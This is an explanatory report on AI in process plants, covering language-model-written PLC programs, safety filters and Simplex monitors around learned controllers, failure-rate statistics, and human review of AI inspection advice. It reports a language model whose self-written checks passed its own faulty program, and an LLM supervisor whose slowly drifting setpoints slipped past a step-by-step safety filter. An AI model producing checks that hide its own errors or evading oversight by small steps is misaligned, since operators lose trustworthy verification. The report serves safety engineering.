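One faulty program was supposed to move four stored bits along by one place. It overwrote the first bit before copying the old value to the second, so the new value spread to all four places at once. The outputs were wrong for two cycles, until a reset happened to correct them, so anyone who checked only the final outputs would have approved the program. Chen and colleagues found that, of 157 programs with faults of this general kind, checking only the final cycle missed 98 and checking every fifth cycle missed 34.

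A program may also issue its commands in the right order and still fail in the plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs completed a job on simulated equipment. One program told a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper was slow, though still within its specified range, the lift went up without the part. An experienced engineer would have made the program wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

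With one attempt and no chance to run its code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of the easy cases and 25 per cent of the hard ones, where separate jobs share equipment. Its programs broke a safety rule, for example by moving a device when an interlock should have prevented it, in 65 per cent of the hard cases about positioning equipment and 32 per cent of those about handling material.

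Kim and colleagues tried four methods that add automatic checking, and none consistently improved the results. In one case, the program waited for a receiving station to confirm that it had the part before releasing it, but the station could confirm this only after the release, so the job could never finish. The program passed its checks because the same language model had written both and made the same mistake in each. A plant that wants an independent check therefore needs another source, such as an engineer who knows the machine or a simulation that someone else built.

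### Why the choice between programming and AI is less clear

A PLC program runs the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. An engineer can read it, test it and lock it, and it won't change when the plant's data change. Safety therefore depends less on whether AI helped write the program than on whether someone checks it before it reaches the equipment. In the Automation World opinion article *Designing Workflows that Link the PLC, Unified Namespaces and AI* (2025), systems integrator Dan Malyszko argues that no AI should change a safety interlock or send unvalidated code to a controller on its own.

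The benefit depends on someone reading the code. An engineer who receives 2,000 lines in a minute may check them less carefully than one who spent a month writing them.

AI used in this way takes over part of the control engineer's work rather than the operator's, at least at first. But if cheaper programs lead plants to automate more manual jobs, conventional controllers could take over the decisions operators make in those jobs, even though no AI runs in the plant.

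### One bad command and the layers around it

A learned controller that acts live can produce a bad command at any moment, with no time for a person to check it first, so engineers surround it with programmed layers. To see what each layer does, suppose a learned controller sets the tank's outlet valve once a minute. The level is 79.5 per cent and should not exceed 80. At the present inflow, a valve position of 50 holds the level steady, and each 10 points below 50 makes the level rise by 0.4 percentage points a minute. The controller then meets a situation unlike anything in its training and outputs 0, which would close the valve completely.

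The simplest layer is a fixed bound on the output. If it keeps the valve between 10 and 90 and lets it move by at most 20 points a minute, the valve goes from 50 to 30 instead of 0. This bound needs no model of the tank and is easy to test, but it is the same at every tank level. A position of 30 would be sensible in a nearly empty tank, but here it would take the level to 80.3 within a minute.

A safety filter takes the situation into account. It checks each command against a model of the process and, if the command is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest safe one. Schoellig and colleagues describe a predictive version, which in simplified form solves this problem at every step:

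choose the command *u* closest to the learned controller's command

such that some series of later moves keeps the level at or below 80 and ends in a state that a simple controller can hold

In the example, the filter calculates that a valve position of 37.5 would bring the level to exactly 80 after a minute. The valve can then open to 57.5 in the next minute, which will lower the level, so the filter sends 37.5.

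The filter has to plan beyond the next reading because the level can still be within the limit when it is too late to keep it there. If the level is 79.9 and the valve is at 10, the valve can only reach 30 in the next minute at the fastest permitted rate, and the level rises to 80.7, above the limit.

Another kind of filter, the control barrier function, limits how fast the remaining margin may shrink instead of computing a whole plan. The margin here is 80 minus the level, which is now 0.5. If it may fall by at most half in each step, it must be at least 0.25 after the next step, so the valve must be at 43.75 or more. This takes little computing, but it can be hard to find a suitable measure of margin for a process with many variables.

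Engineers can also work out every safe state in advance. That gives the most complete answer, but the work grows very quickly with the number of variables.

All these filters rely on a model and measurements. Suppose the inflow has risen but the filter still uses the old figure, much as the supervisors at Buncefield were unaware of an increase, and the valve now needs to be at 75 to hold the level. At 37.5 the level rises by 1.5 points a minute instead of 0.5, and after a minute it reaches 81. No command can bring it back to 80 within the next minute, so the filter has no solution, and its designer must decide in advance what happens in that case.

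One approach is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. A complex controller runs the process most of the time, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple, trusted controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers first proposed the design for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The cooling controller BCOOLER had a similar arrangement, with Trane's rules as the trusted controller. For the tank, the monitor could switch to a PID controller whenever the level passes 80. The PID controller opens the valve to 57.5 and then to 77.5, and the level peaks at 81.7 before it begins to fall.

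The advantage of Simplex is that its safety argument depends on the trusted controller and the switch, so nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller. The switch must act while the trusted controller can still recover, and engineers again need knowledge of the process to work out when that is. If the inflow is greater than the fully open outlet can carry, the PID controller can't stop the tank from overflowing either. A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor backup because it would fail in the same ways as the first. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the established defence is to give the backup a different design.

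Suppose the level gauge sticks at 79.5. The bound, the filter and the Simplex monitor all use its reading. Every minute, the learned controller outputs 0 and the filter sends 37.5 instead, which would be safe if the gauge and the assumed inflow were right. But the true level rises by 1.5 points a minute and reaches 90 after seven minutes. At 90, a separate level switch triggers the interlock, and the PLC closes the inlet valve.

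The interlock doesn't need to predict anything, but it fails if the PLC stops or the inlet valve jams. The level then reaches 95 about three minutes later, and the safety instrumented system acts using its own switch, logic and a second valve. If that valve takes two minutes to close, the level stops at 98 or lower. This layer can fail too, as it did at Buncefield, and it covers only the dangers its designers identified, so it would not react if the wrong chemical were flowing into the tank. None of these layers would stop a learned controller from ruining a batch while the level was safe.

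### How a safety filter can cause trouble

A filter can do harm even when its model is right. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, prove that a filter that uses a control barrier function can keep its own limit while causing another part of the system to grow without bound. As a rough comparison, a filter could protect one tank by sending all the surplus liquid to the next. The paper gives mathematical conditions that rule this out, which engineers need to check for each process. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions another problem, chattering, in which a filter rapidly starts and stops intervening, which could wear out a valve in a plant.

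The most detailed test of a filter around a language model used a simulated distillation column. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposed two purity setpoints every five minutes. Before each proposal took effect, a program copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. If the simulated column broke any limit, the program blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted setpoints.

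In one operating condition, after a rise in the feed, the language model failed in six of ten runs because it began to propose the column's drifted purities as the new targets. The filter cut the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for an MPC controller.

But the filter did not stop the drift from starting. Each early step was small and safe for the next 30 minutes, so it passed all nine checks. By the time the filter began to block proposals, the last accepted setpoints had already drifted. In one run it blocked the language model's proposal to return to the specification, because the jump was too large for the column. Adding one line to the language model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs. A filter that judges one command at a time can miss a dangerous series of commands, so somebody also has to watch for slow trends.

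The filter blocked setpoints 590 times, and 534 of those blocks came from a poorly chosen limit. The target purity for the top product and its upper safety limit were both 99 per cent, so an excess of a few thousandths of a percentage point counted as a violation. Of all 590 blocks, 318 were useful because they replaced off-specification setpoints with correct ones. In another 221, the filter blocked correct setpoints and then put the same ones back. At one operating point it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and none could start because there were no earlier setpoints to use. A small gap between the target and the limit would probably have prevented the pointless blocks and let those runs start. In a real control room, operators who saw hundreds of pointless blocks might well turn the filter off.

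The filter also made its predictions with the same simulation that stood in for the column, an advantage it would not have in a plant. A real column never matches its model exactly, so a real filter would miss more dangerous proposals, block more safe ones, or both. Rosenthal's results also leave it unclear whether a language model was suited to the job. It did much better than MPC at bringing the column to its targets from a distant starting point, but its errors were about ten times as large as MPC's when holding the column steady against disturbances, which is most of what a column controller does.

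### What a record without failures can prove

If these layers are so much trouble, a plant might prefer to run the learned controller for a few years and rely on its record. A clean record proves less than most people expect. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is then

e^(−λn)

which is the usual formula for reliability, as University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from Sha's work, explains. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

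e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After *n* hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

ENEOS Materials reports roughly four years of continuous running for its butadiene column, or about 35,000 hours. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one failure in about 12,000 hours, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to show that. Showing a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years on one unit. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to 54 years.

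A hundred similar columns running at once could collect 300,000 hours in about four months. However, they would all have to use the same controller in similar conditions, and those four months might not include a winter. Simulation is faster still, but it tests the controller on a simulated column, so any errors in the simulator affect the results.

Retraining also limits what a failure count can establish. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day, so on a strict reading each version had a 24-hour record, which supports a bound of one failure in eight hours. Engineers can reasonably assume that today's version resembles yesterday's, but they must base that assumption on how the system works, because the failure count doesn't establish it.

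What counts as a failure also matters. The plant could have gone four years without an accident only because an interlock blocked the controller's dangerous commands. Most of the 35,000 hours will also have been routine, so they provide little evidence of how the controller would behave in an emergency.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety instrumented systems have to meet much stricter targets. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts less than about once a year, such as a high-level trip, the level depends on the average chance that it will fail when needed. For a system that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures. The last column below shows how long one unit would have to run without a failure to demonstrate the least demanding rate in each band, calculated with the 3/n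 rule.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if acting often or continuously | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours | 3,400 years |
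| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours | 34,000 years |

A learned controller with a clean record of 34 years would thus only just reach the lowest level. Even for conventional equipment, engineers demonstrate the higher levels without waiting for such a record. They calculate the figures from the failure records of simple parts in many plants, test the installed parts regularly, and follow strict procedures to prevent design mistakes. These methods work for a level switch because it has few ways to fail and engineers know most of them, but there is no comparable list of failure modes for a neural network.

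Plant operators do not usually expect such figures from an ordinary PID loop either. They accept that it will sometimes fail and add a safety instrumented system to act when it does, and they can treat a learned controller the same way. Suppose the safety system fails once in every 200 times it is needed, which is within the SIL 2 range, and the present controller lets the tank reach the trip point once in ten years. The tank would then overflow about once in 2,000 years.

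This calculation assumes that the controller and the safety system fail independently. A shared sensor, power supply or maintenance mistake can disable both at once, just as one stuck gauge disabled all three alarms at Buncefield. The real risk is then much higher than the calculated risk.

The calculation also depends on how often the safety system has to act. A learned controller often saves money by running closer to a limit. If the new controller reaches the trip point once a year instead of once every ten years, the tank will overflow about once in 200 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. A plant that installs a learned controller should therefore count how often the filter intervenes, the trusted controller takes over and the interlocks act. These events are much more common than accidents, so an increase can show up within weeks.

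## How AI advice changes the decisions workers make

In advisory mode, a person has to catch the learned system's mistakes, as ENEOS Materials' operators did for six months. People can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. In an experiment at a Siemens factory, rejecting good advice did far more damage than accepting bad advice.

### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of presenting AI advice to inspectors. The researchers ran the experiment in Zug, Switzerland, in summer 2021, with the entire available workforce of one shift. Of the 56 participants, six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two for obvious misbehaviour, such as approving every board. The other 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience.

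Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject images of 200 printed circuit boards, with a picture of a faultless board for reference. Twenty-eight of the boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component. An AI system gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. A randomly chosen group saw only the score. The rest also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the AI suspected a defect. Such a heatmap is a form of explainable AI because it shows what the AI's output is based on.

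The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved every board would score 50 per cent on this measure, even though 86 per cent of the boards were good.

Across 9,600 assessments, workers who saw only the score averaged 88.6 per cent, which was worse than the 95.6 per cent the AI achieved alone. Workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of them beat the AI. Both groups took about five seconds a board.

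Every group used AI, so the experiment can show only the effect of adding the heatmap to the score, not whether the AI made anyone a better inspector.

The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about five of the 200 boards. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4 per cent of its wrong outputs, or about four boards each. But they also overruled 6.5 per cent of its 195 correct outputs, so each worker added about 13 mistakes. Workers who saw heatmaps overruled 96.9 per cent of the wrong outputs and only 1.4 per cent of the correct ones.

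### When a second look helps

A short formula gives the result of this kind of review for any AI system. If the AI errs at rate *e*, and people catch a share *c* of its errors and wrongly override a share *w* of its correct outputs, then

combined error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The first part is the AI errors that people miss, and the second is the errors they add.

An AI that is wrong about 5 per cent of boards would make 50 errors in 1,000. At the Siemens rates, workers with only the score would correct 43 of those errors but wrongly overturn 62 of the 950 correct verdicts. That leaves 69 errors, or 6.9 per cent, which is worse than the 5 per cent with no review. With heatmaps, workers would miss one or two of the AI's errors and add about 13 of their own, for an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

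Review reduces errors only when the combined rate is below *e*, which works out as

e > w / (w + c)

People improve the AI's results only if its error rate is above about 7 per cent when they see the score alone, or above 1.4 per cent when they see heatmaps. The Siemens AI's error rate was 2.5 per cent, so people made its results worse with the score alone and better with heatmaps.

Because the AI is usually right, wrong overrides matter more than missed errors. If the workers with only the score had caught every AI error in the 5 per cent example, the combined error rate would still have been 6.2 per cent. Training inspectors to be more suspicious of the AI could therefore easily increase errors.

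The AI in this experiment dates from 2021, and a newer system might make fewer mistakes on the same boards. If the AI's error rate were 1 per cent, workers reviewing its decisions with heatmaps would have an error rate of 1.4 per cent, unless they also became less inclined to overrule it.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the catch rate is fixed. The Siemens catch rates come from the same five boards, and 14 per cent of the boards were defective, far more than these workers would normally see. When errors are rare, people have less reason to look for them and may become more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked.

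Qi and Wang (2026) analyse this mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker with limited time puts less effort into each case as the AI improves, to get through more cases. This is sensible if the worker judges the AI correctly. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range a better AI leads to a worse joint result. A worker who underrates it still benefits as it improves, but more slowly. Qi and Wang also cite research by Bastani and Cachon, which found that employers find it harder to reward vigilance as AI becomes more reliable.

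This is theory, but the Siemens figures indicate how large the effect could be. If the AI's error rate fell from 5 to 4 per cent while the catch rate with heatmaps fell from 97 to 60 per cent, the combined error would nearly double, from 1.5 to 2.9 per cent.

### When one kind of error costs more

The formula also counts every error equally, although shipping a defective board usually costs more than scrapping a good one. The two kinds of error can be counted separately in the Siemens results, as averages over the workers in each group.

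| Per 200 boards | Defective boards approved (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with score only | 5 | 8 |
| Workers with heatmaps | 2 | 0.7 |

Workers who saw only the AI's score rejected more good boards and passed more defective ones than the AI did alone, so that arrangement was worse however the two errors are weighed. Workers with heatmaps rejected fewer good boards than the AI but passed just as many defective ones. They corrected nearly all the AI's mistakes, but also approved about two defective boards that it had rightly rejected. If only missed defects mattered, having these workers spend five seconds on each board would have achieved almost nothing.

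Such a plant could instead reject a board whenever either the AI or the worker rejects it. At the rates in the experiment, fewer than one defective board per 1,000 inspected would then get through, compared with ten for the AI alone. The plant would also reject at most four good boards in every 200. These figures assume that inspectors would work just as carefully knowing they could no longer overrule a rejection, which the experiment did not test.

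Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2024, in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The AI alone missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised three false alarms. Radiologists shown heatmaps missed fewer than one of the seven on average but raised about ten false alarms. They made twice as many errors as the AI, yet their decisions were better if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. People have to decide how much worse a missed lesion is, just as they have to decide the cost of a spill from a tank.

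Heatmaps made the radiologists follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With heatmaps, they overruled 51 per cent of its wrong outputs, compared with 58 per cent for radiologists who saw only a score. One likely reason the result differs from the one at Siemens is that an inspector can check the marked spot and see whether a component is there, while a shadow on a lung may stay ambiguous however long a doctor looks.

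### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Explanations can also be wrong. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* by simulating inspection in a chocolate factory. They wrote the AI's verdicts themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could choose exactly when and how it would fail.

In the better controlled of the two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool had five seconds to decide whether an image of a mould of 81 chocolate bars showed a faulty one. The fault was always a small fracture. Before each image, participants saw a message that the chocolate was faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty".

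When the box was in the right place, errors fell from 32.7 to 1.9 per cent. When the simulated AI correctly called a mould faulty but put the box around an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3 to 54.1 per cent. People looked at the box, saw nothing wrong, and often passed the mould. Eye tracking supports this account. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the faulty bar in 54 per cent of cases instead of 75.

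A misplaced explanation thus led people to reject a correct verdict. Misplaced heatmaps could also explain why the Siemens workers approved defective boards that the AI had rejected, but so could haste.

On average, the boxes still helped, with the error rate falling from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Among faulty moulds with a "faulty" message, a correctly placed box reduced the error rate by 31 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 25. If those effects stayed the same, the boxes would help until more than half were misplaced.

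An average can still hide a serious weakness. If an AI system detects one kind of crack but always highlights a reflection instead, inspectors may repeatedly let that crack through. A plant should check the accuracy of highlights separately for each type of defect, and tell inspectors to search the whole item when the highlighted spot looks fine.

People in the chocolate experiment also overlooked many of the faults that the simulated AI had missed: 43 per cent without boxes and 51 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught only about half of these faults, a far smaller share than the Siemens workers did. The participants were not professional inspectors, and the fractures were hard to see in five seconds, so a plant can't assume that the Siemens rate will apply to its own products.

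### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The Siemens experiment would not have qualified because it had no group of unaided workers.

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By this measure, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, an employer choosing purely on performance would have done better using the better one alone.

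The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them lowered its performance by 0.54.

One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 55 per cent of the time and the two together 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. In the formula's terms, they catch more errors and make fewer wrong overrides.

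AI has improved a lot since those experiments. As more systems outperform the people they advise, more workplaces will resemble the hotel review case, unless employers change how people and AI work together. The pooled experiments also drew on doctors, students and online workers, and may not represent how companies use AI.

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations of people and AI, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

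### Learning when to trust the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the Siemens result. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten studies included outcome feedback, telling participants the right answer after each case. Without it, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

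The combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31, when people had explanations but no feedback, and better, by 0.30, when they had both. The second estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 24 results, with a credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had given feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. The pattern is plausible, but a plant should test it on a small scale before redesigning its inspection line around it.

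Heatmaps helped workers at Siemens within a single session. Experienced workers could check each heatmap against the board in front of them, which may have served the same purpose as feedback.

Factories differ in how much feedback they give workers. An electrical test straight after inspection can show a worker within minutes that an approved board doesn't work. A rejected board usually goes to scrap or repair, and if nobody tests it, the inspector never learns whether it was good. Qi and Wang cite de Véricourt and Gurkan's analysis of a similar problem, in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are. A plant could cheaply provide some of the missing feedback by testing a random sample of the boards on which the worker and the AI disagreed, and showing the worker the results.

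### Advice in a control room

A control-room operator's job is harder than an inspector's because the situation changes while the operator is thinking. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice with 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students, so the results apply better to new operators than to experienced ones.

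The researchers divided the participants into four groups, each with more support than the last. The first had a basic alarm system. The second had alarms ranked by importance, and the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and listed the steps to take, shortened to fit the situation. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of research, describes AI support that combined reinforcement learning with an influence diagram, a map of how causes, choices and outcomes affect one another. The paper predates the use of language models as control-room advisers.

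In the two simpler faults, which involved the nitrogen that keeps a methanol tank pressurized, operators with AI reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms than those with only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. When the main nitrogen supply failed, the operators with AI also adjusted the pump more accurately and kept the tank safer.

The third fault, a loss of cooling, set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Here the AI made no clear difference to whether the operators kept the reactor safe. Ranking the alarms reduced failures compared with the basic system, but the evidence is modest because each group had just over 20 people and the researchers made dozens of comparisons. Ranking alarms, which needs no learned system, is probably the better first investment for a plant whose operators face floods of them.

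The experiment also had no run in which the AI handled the faults alone. It shows that advice helped people with the simpler faults, but not whether people advised by the AI would beat a closed-loop controller.

### Scheduling and maintenance

Planners get advice too, and they have more time to question it. Microsoft's *OptiMind* describes a 2026 pilot at a bottling plant in the American Midwest, where planners could ask what would happen if demand shifted or a machine broke down. A small language model turned each question into equations, and conventional optimisation software solved them. Answers usually took 30 to 90 seconds.

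Microsoft reports 29.7 hours of non-productive time a week under the original schedule and 5.9 under the optimised one. The pilot had no control group, and Microsoft supplied the model. A senior manager at the plant had been complaining about the old scheduling system, so another competent optimiser might have achieved much of the same gain. Dividing the work between planner and software is still sensible, because the planner knows which delivery is late and the software can compare far more schedules than a person could.

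Maintenance planning has similar tools but less evidence. *A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026) describes several ways to repair a maintenance timetable after an unexpected event. The planner can have the software recalculate everything, choose from a list of suggestions for each unassigned job, or let the software apply the best-scoring suggestion. The automatic choice is quick and changes little of the timetable, but may not suit the planner's needs. A plant could choose between these options by tracking how often planners depart from the top suggestion and what happens when they do.

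Asking people whether they like a tool doesn't show whether it improves their work. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) reports that experts rated the usability of a system that assigns orders and workers to production lines, and that they preferred its worker assignments. Their ratings don't show whether the resulting plans were better. Qi and Wang describe a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to time the work instead of relying on workers' impressions.

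*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024, covering more than 680,000 chats. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent on suitable chats, while the others handled every chat themselves. Factories could run similar trials by dividing shifts or production lines, but they would need to measure quality as well as speed. In customer service, according to Qi and Wang's review of the research, AI made chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings.

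### How a person and an AI can beat either alone

A person and an AI together can outperform either alone when the person has information the AI lacks or can quickly check its output. For example, an operator may know that someone recalibrated a sensor this morning, or a planner may know that a customer will accept a late order. Qi and Wang cite a 2024 study of demand planning by Brau and colleagues in which a well-designed process for combining planners' judgement with machine learning outperformed both machine learning alone and the usual practice of letting planners adjust a forecast.

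Choosing which decisions people review also helps. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose that AI should inspect products continuously while people look at items when an alert prompts them or when they want to check something. The researchers have not yet tested the design, but the override formula shows why it could work.

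Suppose the AI is wrong about 25 of 1,000 boards, and 20 of those errors are among the 100 boards where its confidence is lowest. Its error rate in that group is 20 per cent, well above the 7 per cent at which review with only a score starts to help. Workers who reviewed just those 100 boards would correct about 17 errors and add about five. Including the five errors among the other 900 boards, 13 would remain, compared with 25 for the AI alone and 67 if the workers reviewed everything, which would also take ten times as much work. With heatmaps, the total number of errors would fall to about seven.

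These figures assume that the AI's errors are concentrated among the boards it classifies with low confidence. If the errors were spread evenly, the 100 boards would contain only two or three of them, and workers with just the score would again do more harm than good. Some of the most dangerous errors are made with high confidence, for example when a kind of defect was missing from the AI's training data. Inspectors therefore also need to see a random sample of the boards the AI classifies with high confidence.

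A plant can measure all of this before it decides who has the final say. It needs a set of boards whose true condition it knows, the AI's verdict on each, and its workers' decisions after seeing that verdict. The catch rate takes longest to measure because AI errors are rare. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, 1,000 boards contain about 25 errors, and a measured catch rate of 86 per cent could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 7,400 boards, or about ten hours of inspection at five seconds per board, which the plant could divide among its workers.

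## Which physical decisions should stay with people

A plant that inspects thousands of circuit boards a week can measure whether inspectors improve on an AI system's verdicts by checking later which boards worked. No plant can collect enough cases to make the same comparison for restarting a reactor after an emergency stop, because a restart may happen only twice a year and a mistake could cause an explosion. Managers therefore have to reason about what a person would add to that decision.

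In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) argue that an operator who responds to alarms can be a valuable safeguard, because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Operators can also go and check the equipment, or notice events nobody planned for. But they need minutes to act, they get tired, and they sometimes overrule a machine that is right.

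### Five tests

Whether it is worth involving a person in a decision depends on how severe the harm would be and how easily it could be reversed, how much time there is to decide, whether the situation is new, whether the choice trades safety against output, and who will be accountable for the result.

Reversibility is a better guide than severity to which decisions should stay with people. If the next correction will undo a mistake, nobody needs to approve the action beforehand, and someone can review the results later. People usually think of severity first, but it is a weak guide by itself because greater possible harm calls for a more reliable decision, and a machine may be more reliable than a person.

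People have the advantage in new situations, because written rules and trained models both become unreliable outside the conditions that engineers foresaw or recorded. But people need time to think, and Bridges and colleagues say a plant should not rely on an operator who would have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) similarly concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, but are less effective under time pressure.

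A choice between safety and output calls for judgement about payoffs, which managers can make in advance or leave to whoever is on shift.

A person who answers for a decision must be able to oversee it effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. An operator who lacks one of these may take the blame for an accident they had no real chance of preventing.

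### How long an operator needs

The time between an alarm and the danger it warns of is called the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

time available = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

Suppose a vessel can withstand 10 bar, its alarm sounds at 8 bar, and a fault raises the pressure by 0.25 bar a minute. The operator then has 8 minutes to respond. She needs one minute to notice the alarm, five to work out the cause, and four to walk to a valve and close it, which makes 10. The vessel reaches its limit before she can close the valve, so she is no safeguard against this fault, however skilled she is. Bridges and colleagues put the chance of failure at 100 per cent when the time is inadequate.

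A faster operator would not count either. Bridges and colleagues want the response to fit within half the time available, to leave a margin, and want to allow more than 5 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 for one in the plant. The vessel would therefore need more than 10 minutes between alarm and limit, or more than 20 if someone has to walk to a valve. The industry guideline EEMUA 191, which Akintoye and Harrow follow, recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm.

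Lowering the pressure at which the alarm sounds may not help. It would have to sound at 5 bar to give 20 minutes' warning. If the vessel normally runs at 6 bar, the alarm would sound constantly, so the plant needs an automatic trip instead.

Akintoye and Harrow reached the same conclusion about a real design for a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene. They simulated faults that overheated a compressor, raised the column's pressure, and drained the liquid from its base. In all three cases, the time between alarm and danger was well below the guideline's minimum, so the alarm could not count as a safeguard.

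Diagnosis often takes up much of the time. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for it in a simple process and 10 in a complex one. They cite older research on nuclear control rooms, which suggests a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99 per cent within 40. Without an alarm, noticing a fault can take even longer. An operator who finds faults by walking round the plant every four hours may notice one four hours late.

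Bridges and colleagues assume that an operator will fail once in every ten alarms, even with enough time to respond. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies counted no risk reduction from operators in their calculations, while others assumed that operators cut the risk by a factor of 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, classes any alarm meant to cut risk more than tenfold, including the operator's part in it, as a safety instrumented system. One failure in ten is the weakest performance that qualifies for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, so on the usual figures even a basic automatic trip is at least as reliable as a trained operator.

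Those figures may underestimate operators. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills on 12 alarms at three companies, in which every operator responded correctly and in time. The average response took between 2 and 7 minutes, and the limits were between 10 and 30. However, each drill began with someone handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it. Some alarms were also drilled only five times, and five successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. It would take 29 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 10 per cent.

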